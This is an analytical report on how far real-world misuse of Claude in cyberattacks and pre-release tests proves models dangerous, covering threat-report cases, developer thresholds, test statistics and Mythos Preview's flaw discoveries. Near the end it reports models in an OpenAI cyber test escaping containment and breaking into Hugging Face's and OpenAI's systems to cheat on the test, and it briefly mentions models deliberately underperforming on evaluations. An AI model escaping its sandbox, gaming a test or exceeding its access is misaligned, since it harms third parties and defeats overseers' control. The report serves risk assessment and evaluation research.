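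A company deciding whether to withdraw one particular model needs to compare it with the next best one, because an attacker who loses access can switch to that. Switching might set the Russian group back by weeks or only by an afternoon. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) recounts another case from the same threat report, in which a consultant used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The finished system ran on local models, so its operators no longer needed Claude and banning the consultant's account did not affect it.

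Bans could provide some of the missing evidence. If an attacker's activity collapses after they lose access to Claude, they probably depended on it. If the attacks continue at the same pace with another model, Claude in particular added little, though AI in general may have added a lot. Anthropic reports that it disrupted each operation, but gives no figures for the attackers' activity before and after the bans.

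### Was the harm large enough?

Very little of the harm in these cases comes close to what the companies' frameworks were written to address. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as mass casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If 17 organisations had each paid the 2025 extortionist $500,000, the usual upper limit of the demands, the ransoms would have totalled $8.5 million. Ransoms are only part of what a break-in costs, but even a total cost a hundred times higher would be less than 1% of $100 billion.

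The harm in the 2026 cases is harder to estimate. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a website where anyone could look up members of a political movement by name. GTG-20006 stole more than 300,000 national identity records in North Africa. Its theft of drone technology could lead to deaths in the war in Ukraine, but nobody can say how many. These harms are serious, and may be lasting for some of the people in those databases, but none is a documented catastrophe.

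An attack that does little harm can still show that a model is dangerous, because a threshold concerns what the model could do. At an energy company, the ShinyHunters operators claimed they could remotely control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. If true, that access could have allowed physical damage that they did not attempt. But this was the criminals' own claim, and they had a reason to frighten the victim.

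An AI's autonomy in an attack also doesn't indicate how severe the attack was. Anthropic describes autonomy and severity as "separate axes" and reports that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. So when a company announces that AI did most of an attack, we learn something about labour costs but little about damage.

### Skilled and unskilled attackers

One might expect skilled state hackers to let a model run with little supervision but gain little from it, since they could have done the work anyway. Weak attackers would gain a lot but do less damage.

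In the 2026 cases, however, Anthropic places the ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist at the most autonomous end of its range. It places GTG-20006 in the middle because a person chose each target, although some scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and copied files with nobody involved. State hackers want particular secrets and often want to stay hidden for months, so they may have more reason to keep control than a criminal who will take data from anyone.

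GTG-20006 also gained speed, though it already had the expertise. Security companies slow attackers down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the attackers to write new versions. Automating the rewriting lets attackers get past this defence with less effort.

The expected trade-off between severe harm and uplift is more convincing as a claim about what can be proved. The attackers most able to cause severe harm were already skilled, which makes their uplift the hardest to demonstrate. Those with the clearest uplift have not caused harm on that scale. No case in the report combines an attacker shown to be incapable beforehand with harm close to OpenAI's threshold. GTG-10007 comes closest, since it involved students, government targets and unknown flaws in security products, but it meets neither condition.

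### Model, software or skill?

A model cannot attack a network without supporting software, such as the framework that people built for the 2025 espionage campaign. Since building that framework was the hardest part of the attack, one could argue that the attack showed how good the attackers' engineers were.

By 2026 that argument had weakened, because anyone could download a comparable framework. Anthropic found the hacktivist and another group using PentAGI, a public program for automated security testing, or similar tools. An attack that relies on free software shows what the model can do for almost anyone who installs that software.

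The companies' thresholds also allow for such software. OpenAI's Critical level concerns a "tool-augmented" model, and Google tries to test its models with the kind of supporting software others are likely to build. An evaluator should therefore ask whether another person with the same model and freely available software would get a similar result, not what the model could have done without the framework.

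An attack's success may still depend on the operator's skill. In GTG-20006, people mainly edited the instruction files that guided Claude's work, and a page or two of such instructions can contain years of experience. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sees the danger in AI used "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

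Controlled tests can separate the contributions of the model, the software and the operator better than a criminal investigation can, because the tester can change the model and keep the other two the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models had gone from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to completing half of them. This supports the view that better models account for some of what attackers can now do, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed to any particular attack.

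### Evidence from Britain and Japan

National authorities see attacks from the victims' side and do not sell the models, so their evidence avoids one of the main problems with Anthropic's. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that attackers were using automated frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The frameworks worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run.

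The agency also stressed that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. The tools that the AI agents used gave a typical attacker nothing previously out of reach, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Yet it concluded that the frameworks gave "an uplift in capability". These findings are compatible because a person with enough time could check thousands of systems for known weaknesses, but few people do, while an agent can check them all quickly and find the ones left unprotected.

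Anthropic reached much the same conclusion, that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. The undocumented WordPress flaw and the unknown flaws in security products are consistent with this, because exploiting a new flaw is not the same as inventing a new kind of attack. Finding a specific flaw that nobody has noticed is hard, but defenders have dealt with flaws of this general type for decades.

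The findings also fit the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods. The agency thought that only highly capable states would soon be able to exploit AI's full potential in advanced operations. GTG-10007 makes that prediction look doubtful, unless the two students had more backing than Anthropic found.

The timing is less clear. On November 3, three weeks before it reported the rise, the NCSC warned that many more attacks were coming. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not by then seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Perhaps the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses, which would reconcile the two statements. By December the agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*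 (2026).

Japan has more precise numbers but a weaker link to AI. Its Personal Information Protection Commission counted 166 reported data leaks from unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October (*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, 2026). The daily average rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. The whole previous fiscal year had only 1,256, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

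Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the commission's table does not count these separately. The table also counts reports rather than attacks. When a company hands personal data to a contractor and someone breaks into the contractor, both may report the same incident, and one break-in at a large supplier could add dozens of reports. Breaches through contractors have been increasing, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

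Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives a much lower count of 193 incidents at Japanese companies in all of October, up 138% from September. Both counts show a sharp rise but differ on its size. The rise could come from AI, from one or two badly protected suppliers, or from both.

Anthropic can connect a particular model to a particular break-in but cannot show harm on a national scale. Japan's national figures come closer to showing such harm, with leaks affecting a cumulative 260 million people (many counted more than once), but they don't link the leaks to any model.

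### The companies' thresholds in 2025

Attacks can more easily prove that a model is dangerous if "dangerous" was defined before they happened. OpenAI and Google both had such a definition for cybersecurity in 2025. Each applied only to the company's own models, so applying them to Claude means asking whether a model with its abilities would have met either definition if OpenAI or Google had built it.

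A model reached OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gave two examples. A model could automate whole attacks, from start to finish, on targets with reasonable defences, or it could automate the work of finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations.

Whether the 2025 espionage campaign qualifies depends on how strictly one reads OpenAI's threshold. People approved each move into a new stage, so the operation was not automated from end to end, and Anthropic did not report that Claude found any previously unknown flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the threshold vague and objects to the word "automating", since AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. But OpenAI introduces its two examples with "including", which suggests that a model could remove a bottleneck in some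 other way. OpenAI also describes the risk as a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, not new kinds.

On that reading, the campaign probably met the High level. If one operator did the work of about ten people, as Anthropic estimated, a shortage of skilled labour was less of an obstacle than before. This is uncertain because the estimate was preliminary, the operators had to check Claude's results, and outsiders don't know how well defended the few breached organisations were. Still, the evidence is at least as good as OpenAI's later basis for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

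GTG-10007 fits the strict wording better, because its activity was close to literal automated discovery and exploitation. Its programme took a device's software and produced tested attack code with little human involvement, and the group tried to exploit the same types of device at several government organisations.

To reach the Critical level, a model had to develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a general goal. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) The 2025 campaign did not come close, because it used standard tools, known methods and human approval. GTG-10007 came closer, but it involved only a few families of devices, not the many critical systems required.

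Google's threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", required "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This version took effect on September 22, 2025, around a week after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, and was in force when Anthropic made the case public. It set no figure for "severe scale". Expected harm is the harm of an attack multiplied by its probability, added up over all the attacks that the model would make possible. A model could therefore reach the threshold before any catastrophe, but someone would have to estimate how many serious attacks it adds. One campaign with a handful of successful intrusions and no published damage estimate is not enough evidence for that calculation, so it did not show whether Claude had reached Google's threshold.

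Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from May 14, set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but none for cyber operations. It listed cyber operations separately, as an ability that needed "ongoing assessment" and might later require stronger safeguards. The company explained that the right threshold was not yet clear, and that such skills might be useful for defence.

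Anthropic's policy gave "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" as one example of what the company was watching for. Six months later, Anthropic published a report on a quite similar use of its own model, which is now the best-known case of observed misuse. The match is imperfect, since the policy described destructive attacks and the group stole data. But even a closer match would not have triggered anything automatically, because Anthropic was the one company without a rule for deciding whether such a case counted.

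### What an attack can settle

A single well-documented attack can prove that a model is capable of something. In the 2025 and 2026 cases, Claude ran commands in real networks, stole real data and, with people choosing the targets, carried operations through many steps. These cases are enough to reject the view that Claude could only advise hackers, or that it could work only in artificial puzzles.

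An attack can't by itself prove a claim that compares outcomes with and without a model, because it shows only the outcome with the model. More detailed logs would show what Claude did, but not what the hacktivist could have done alone. To learn that, investigators need evidence from outside the attack, such as the attacker's earlier record or a trial in which similar people attempt similar work with and without the model.

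Attacks are also weak evidence of the upper limit of a model's ability. The 2026 cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which had safeguards that greatly reduced their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. That absence does not show that Fable and Mythos were less capable. Attackers use the models they can get, so misuse shows a minimum level of ability in those models.

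Observed misuse is therefore conclusive evidence of only a modest danger. The evidence is very strong that released models can do much of the work of ordinary cybercrime and espionage. The evidence is good, but not decisive, that they have made such attacks cheaper and easier to repeat, which was roughly OpenAI's definition of High. No attack described here establishes that a model gives someone the power to cause harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe, which is the danger that matters most.

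## Why tests before release can leave the question open

Anthropic tested its Claude models for cyber ability before releasing them, so we can compare the test results with what attackers did soon afterwards. The comparison is only approximate, because Anthropic's reports on the two 2025 campaigns mention Claude Code, which works with several models, but do not name the model used.

### The test record

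Release dates narrow down which Claude models the attackers could have used. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks benchmark scores, lists Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 under May 22, 2025, Opus 4.1 under August 5 and Sonnet 4.5 under September 29. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September, so the newest released model its operators could have used was Opus 4.1. The newest model available for the extortion case is less clear, because Anthropic's accounts of the timing differ. In August it wrote that the attacker had hit the 17 organisations in the previous month, but in November it wrote that it had identified the case in June, before Opus 4.1 was released. Either attacker may have used an older model.

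Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on "capture the flag" challenges in web applications, cryptography and several other specialities. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. Opus 4 solved 31 and Sonnet 4 solved 25. The categories in Anthropic's system card add up to 58 challenges, but *From Scripts to Strategy*, by Irregular, the security company that helped run the tests, gives the same numbers of solutions out of 48. By Anthropic's count, Opus 4 solved 23 of the 29 easy challenges, which would take a skilled person less than an hour and a half, but only 8 of the 29 harder ones.

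Anthropic treated its network tests as the main indicators of catastrophic risk. In four challenges, the model had to explore several connected machines and break into them. Opus 4 solved two and Sonnet 4 solved one. No Claude model had previously solved such a challenge without help. Anthropic also used three larger simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, where the model acted through Incalmo, a program built for directing attacks. Opus 4 generally did better on these networks than the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic did not test Sonnet 4 on them.

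Anthropic concluded that neither model showed "catastrophically risky capabilities" in cybersecurity. In July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) added that Opus 4 consistently completed multi-step attacks that earlier models had failed to complete, but had trouble following long plans when it met unexpected obstacles.

Opus 4.1, the newest model the espionage group could have used, got much less testing. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes it as an incremental improvement and reports that the company ran only automated tests, used only some of its cyber challenges and arranged no new testing by governments. The model solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public collection, compared with 16 for Opus 4.

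Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 about two weeks after detecting an espionage campaign that used an earlier and presumably weaker model. Sonnet 4.5 outperformed its predecessors on most cyber tests, but the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports feedback from expert testers that it was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Six weeks after the release, Anthropic announced that the earlier model had carried out most of the espionage campaign "largely autonomously".

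The two statements are just about compatible. People approved the main steps of the campaign and the attackers' framework kept track of the plan, while Anthropic had tested Sonnet 4.5 without such a framework. But a reader who relied on the September document would not have expected the November report.

The tests did better on the question Anthropic had designed them to answer, whether the models could cause a catastrophe, and neither campaign was catastrophic. Tests had also shown Anthropic that cyber ability was doubling in six months. In the espionage case, the company was struck by how quickly attackers had used that ability at scale.

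The Opus 4 results even hinted at the extortion case. One of Anthropic's scenarios was a large increase in small attacks by unsophisticated criminals. The company wrote that a model with only moderate success rates could meaningfully help novices attack web applications, and Opus 4 had solved all 11 easy web challenges. The tests therefore did not predict the campaigns or rule them out.

### Substitutes for real targets

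Testers cannot observe the harm they are worried about, so they test a proxy for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, since nobody can test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with AI.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a model's failure at a substitute task is evidence of safety only if success at that task is necessary for success at the real one. If an attacker can reach the same result by another route, the model's failure proves little.

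Anthropic set its models nine challenges in which they had to find a flaw in a program on a remote server and use it to take control. It considered these challenges effective for ruling danger out, since consistent success was "likely a minimum requirement" for giving attackers meaningful help. Opus 4 solved five and Sonnet 4 solved three, none of them hard. Yet Claude gave attackers a good deal of help that summer, much of it in attacks that used standard tools and stolen logins. Either success on the easier challenges was enough, or the attackers' methods did not depend on this skill.

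Tests also fix the target in advance, while many attackers can choose theirs. The extortionist picked victims largely because their systems looked vulnerable. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessors on nine simulated networks, and in five of them no model obtained any of the critical data. The company saw this as a sign of "a critical gap" in the model's ability to run attacks by itself. That is reassuring about a spy who needs files from one particular ministry, but less so about a criminal, who can give up on well-defended companies and rob weaker ones.

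The most realistic test would be to let the model attack a hospital or a bank, which would be a crime. Cybersecurity testers can partly avoid this problem, because companies legally hire professionals to break into their networks and can let an AI model try too. But a company that volunteers is probably better defended than a typical victim, and it will put some systems off limits. Biology has no comparable test for the worst outcomes.

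Even an isolated test can cause real harm. In July 2026, models in an OpenAI cyber test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. Musheno, who recounts the incident for the think tank CSIS, argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce sensitive real-world settings, and that they should not do so after such failures of containment.

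### What attackers add after release

Tests before release measure what a model can do with the software and budget available at the time. Attackers can use better software and a larger budget. *Safety Cases* (2024) concludes that a developer who argues that a model is incapable of harm needs a large safety margin, since better supporting software could later make the same model dangerous.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) shows how much a model's test results can depend on the budget. In CyberGym, a benchmark built from real open-source software, a model must reproduce known flaws from a short description. Under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per flaw, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9% of the tasks. With no limit and 30 attempts per task, it succeeded on 66.7%, at about $45 per task. The share of projects in which it found new flaws rose from 5% to over 33%. Models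 several generations older also achieved impressive results with repeated attempts.

Test results also depend on the software supporting the model. Sonnet 4 did better on CyberGym when Anthropic ran it than when the benchmark's creators did. Anthropic attributes the difference to better software and looser limits, since the creators allowed only short outputs and 100 steps per task. The company suspects that existing tests miss a "sizable overhang" of ability that more attempts and better software would reveal.

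Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated networks without Incalmo, the software it had given Opus 4. It let the model work from an ordinary command line instead, because stronger models needed such software less. At about the same time, the espionage group was running Claude through its purpose-built framework. The tests that Anthropic called its most realistic therefore left out an important part of the real attack.

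Poorly chosen instructions can also hide a model's ability. On one set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, both below the older Sonnet 3.7's score of 0.440. Anthropic thought this might be partly because it had tuned the instructions for the older model.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to deal with this problem when the danger is misuse by giving testers advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusal training and permission to train it further. This works less well for open-weight models, which attackers can also retrain, with no deadline, and for models that might deliberately underperform.

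### How many attempts it takes

Suppose a model fails every one of n trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. Anthropic's rule was 30 attempts per challenge, so a model that failed all 30 could still have had a success rate of almost 10%.

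Attackers as a group can make far more attempts than a tester. If a model succeeds at some attack once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who runs 300 trials has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of seeing no success. Attackers who then make 10,000 attempts will succeed ten times on average, and the chance that every attempt fails is about 0.005% (0.999^10,000).

Any large AI developer can afford thousands of trials, so cost alone does not explain why testers run so few. In the 30-attempt CyberGym runs, Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of $1.53 per attempt, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $15,300. Building thousands of different realistic targets is much harder than paying for the attempts, but the 3/n rule in effect requires them because it assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success.

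Repeated attempts at one task often break that assumption. Imagine that a tester builds ten networks and the model fails 30 times on each. That makes 300 trials, and the rule gives an upper bound of 1%. But if each network either has a weakness that the model can find or does not, the repeats add almost nothing and the tester really has ten trials. The model could then still be able to break into 26% of such networks. (The rule would give 30%, since it slightly overstates the bound when n is small.)

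The same dependence can protect a victim. If attackers make all 10,000 attempts against one well-defended bank, the attempts may all fail for the same reason, so success is nearly certain only when they spread the attempts over many targets. Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their success rate, but repeated failures can alert a defender or get an account banned.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a partial solution that does not assume every request is equally risky. The researchers estimate the probability that each request in a sample produces a harmful response. The highest probability in the sample grows predictably with the number of requests, so they can extrapolate to the much larger number that a released model will receive. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, and covered behaviour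 such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

A developer can therefore anticipate some rare failures before release. But the forecasts concern what a model writes, which may not work against a real target. They are also less useful if attackers' requests differ from those in the sample.

### The price of a rigorous negative

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also consider testing for several dangerous capabilities at once. Each test could give a false all-clear, so the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of tests. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, this lowers the permitted error rate for each test from 5% to 0.5% and raises the number of consecutive failures needed to show a success rate below 1% from 299 to 528.

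They also propose using a *sequential probability ratio test* to reduce the number of trials. The tester recalculates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops as soon as it is decisive. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same level of confidence.

Strict tests often fail to clear models that are below the limit. If the limit is a 1% success rate and a model's true rate is 0.5%, the model will fail 299 trials in a row only 22% of the time. In the other 78% of cases, the tester sees at least one success and cannot rule out the danger with those trials. A developer can avoid such inconclusive results only by running more trials or accepting a higher limit.

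### Noticing a threshold late

A developer who tests every new model may still notice a dangerous one too late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level that any test has detected. In their model, a test never detects a level above the system's true one, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

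The tests reveal that a system has passed a threshold only if they detect an ability somewhere between the threshold and the system's true level. In the simplest version, the tests are equally sensitive at every level, and the probability of detection is

P = 1 − e^(−kd)

where d is the distance by which the system has passed the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. If sensitivity varies along the scale, its integral over that distance replaces kd.

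For illustration, let one unit of distance be the progress from one generation of models to the next, and let k be 1. When a system has just reached the threshold, d is 0 and so is the probability of detection. One generation later the probability is 63%, and after three generations it is 95%. On average, the estimate is about one generation behind the truth. Tests that are twice as sensitive halve these delays.

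Bova and colleagues attribute poor detection to uncertainty about how fast capabilities will grow and to competition between developers, which can discourage investment in tests or stop companies from acting on the results. They recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for much more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump does not go unnoticed for long.

Their results come from theory and simulation, and they acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests would be difficult to measure. A single scale of danger is also a large simplification, since a model can be much better at writing attack code than at planning a long operation. But any imperfect set of tests, however careful, will tend to lag while models keep improving.

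### Benchmarks that every model passes

A benchmark is *saturated* when models score at or near its maximum, so that it no longer distinguishes between them. With ten attempts at each puzzle, Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% of Cybench in February 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% seven months later. According to Section 3 of an online summary of a later Anthropic system card, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89% with a single attempt per puzzle, Sonnet 4.6 reached 96%, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reached 100%. Cybench therefore can't distinguish Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to trusted cyber defenders.

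Once harmless and dangerous models are both almost certain to get a perfect score on a test, that score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provides almost no evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

Cybench scores were hard to compare even before saturation. Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 puzzles (56%) in its own system card and 16 of 35 (46%) in the Opus 4.1 card, while TakeOverBench lists its score as 38%. Anthropic used different selections of puzzles for the two cards, and TakeOverBench may have allowed fewer attempts.

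In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the consequences of saturation. Lawrence Chan of METR, which tests AI models, explained that developers had implicitly relied on low scores to justify release, on the reasoning that a model that could not pass a biology quiz could hardly help to make a bioweapon. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, predicted that such "inability arguments" would fail within a year. He was about right for cybersecurity, since in early 2026 OpenAI could no longer use its test results to place GPT-5.3-Codex below the High threshold.

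The argument weakens before a benchmark is completely saturated. The UK AI Security Institute considers it sound for sufficiently weak models but thinks confidence in it should fall as scores approach the danger threshold. A developer can write a harder test, but it may take time to learn which scores on the new test indicate danger.

### Ability and use

A developer could measure a model's ability perfectly and still not know how many attacks to expect. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, makes this point about benchmarks such as ExploitGym, in which a model must develop working attacks from 898 known starting points. These benchmarks measure what a model can do but not the probability of a real incident.

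A simple way to see the difference is to write the expected number of successful attacks as

people who try × attempts per person × success rate

Tests before release estimate only how often an attempt succeeds, but the number of successful attacks also depends on how many attempts people make. If 1% of attempts succeed, 1,000 people who each try ten times will carry out 100 successful attacks on average, while a model with a 10% success rate causes none if nobody tries. The number of people who try depends on what attackers want, what else they could use and how likely they are to get caught.

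A model can be capable even if no attackers are interested in using it. But a threshold based on expected harm, like Google's in 2025, requires estimating all three numbers. Observed misuse gives some information about the first two, which no test of the model alone can provide.

### What a positive result proves

One could object that developers don't need to rule anything out, because tests can prove danger directly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that a single success "conclusively establishes" an ability and sets a minimum for what the model can do. On this view, decisive proof should often come before release, since testers use a model first.

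The objection is right that a test can show that a model can do a task. Whether the result also shows that the model would enable a particular harm depends on how closely the test resembles real targets, what the attacker could do without the model, and whether safeguards would stop them. In May 2025, Anthropic found that Opus 4 could solve two of the network challenges. It wrote that any success on these challenges was significant, but the results did not show whether a criminal could use the model to rob 17 organisations.

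Even a claim about ability requires an assumption if it goes beyond the exact tasks in the test. A program that contained the answers to all 40 Cybench puzzles and could do nothing else would score 100% without any skill at hacking. Memorisation is a concern for Cybench because its puzzles come from past competitions, and solutions to such puzzles often circulate online.

Private tests make it harder for a model to score well by remembering published answers. Anthropic and Irregular wrote 23 new challenges for Sonnet 4.5, which outperformed earlier models on them, so its progress did not come only from memory. It still scored near zero on the hardest group. Results like these help predict performance on similar challenges, but real targets do not come from a standard set, and a model could do better or worse against them.

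Tests that more closely resemble the harm require fewer assumptions about what a model can do. A model that solves a puzzle about a browser flaw may be far from able to attack a real browser. The experts who watched Astra break into a hardened browser no longer had to infer that ability from a puzzle.

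## Dangerous capabilities shown before release

Claude Mythos Preview had broken into real software in tests before Astra did. Anthropic announced those results on April 7, 2026, when only the company and about 50 partner organisations could use the model. Later in the year, models being tested broke into the systems of real companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These cases are the best evidence against the view that decisive proof comes only after release. They differ in who can check the proof and in whether producing it caused damage.

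### Unknown flaws in real software

Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's cyber benchmarks, so the company needed a harder test. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report giving the model real programs and asking it to find security flaws that nobody had reported. They concluded that such a discovery "must be genuine", since the model could not have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about.

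The model worked in a closed environment and almost never needed human help after the first request. Anthropic reported thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash machines over a network.

To attack someone through a flaw, an attacker also needs an *exploit*, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. However, Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit for one flaw in software that keeps a cloud service's customers separate from each other.

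### Checking the findings

Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe involve errors in how a program uses memory. A standard tool detects these errors as a program runs, so a tester can quickly separate real flaws from invented ones. Outside security firms then reproduce the findings and judge their severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had by May examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical, so the model was much better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity.

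By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 6,009 real flaws among the 6,376 candidates that outside firms had reviewed, or 94%. These figures cover all Claude models. The firms had not reviewed about 31,600 other candidates, and a smaller share of those may be real flaws, because Anthropic prioritizes the most severe findings.

Software maintainers provide another check, since they have no reason to fix a flaw that doesn't exist. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of each report on a flaw it could not yet describe safely. Once the full report is released, anyone can compare it with the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had the finding when it published the fingerprint. Until then, the fingerprint is not evidence that the flaw is real.

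Outsiders could check very little at first. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, noted that Anthropic's public count had stayed at 27 fixes for nearly three weeks.

The situation had improved by November, when maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, though that is still only about one in eight. Many maintainers of free software are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down, so the low number is weak evidence that the other flaws aren't real. Even a few dozen confirmed flaws in well-tested programs would show that the model can find them.

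Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, suggests he may be right about finding flaws but not about exploiting them. On a combined index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

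This dispute matters more for Anthropic's marketing than for the question of how dangerous the models are. If older models could find the same flaws, then models had this ability earlier than Anthropic thought.

### What outside testers measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

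*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in 3 of 10. These results show that the model can finish both networks, but ten attempts are too few to measure how reliably. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

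The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Why a flaw in real software is strong proof

A flaw in OpenBSD is in software that people use, so nobody has to judge how closely the test resembles a real target. Maintainers can also check Anthropic's claim by running the code themselves. Once several independent people have reproduced the result, the false-alarm probability in the likelihood ratio is close to zero.

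The software's history also gives some idea of what people could do without the model, which the records of an attack do not. Many skilled people examined OpenBSD over 27 years without reporting this flaw. The comparison is imperfect because perhaps nobody had made the same effort. Anthropic ran its search about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and a human expert might also have found something for that money.

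In its system card, Anthropic gave the large increase in capabilities as its reason for not making Mythos Preview generally available. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These results therefore gave a developer strong enough evidence to change its plans before general release.

### Tests that reached real systems

The tests of Mythos Preview described so far harmed nobody, but in OpenAI's cyber test of July 2026, models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

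OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They exploited several previously unknown flaws in the process, but none of this improved their test scores.

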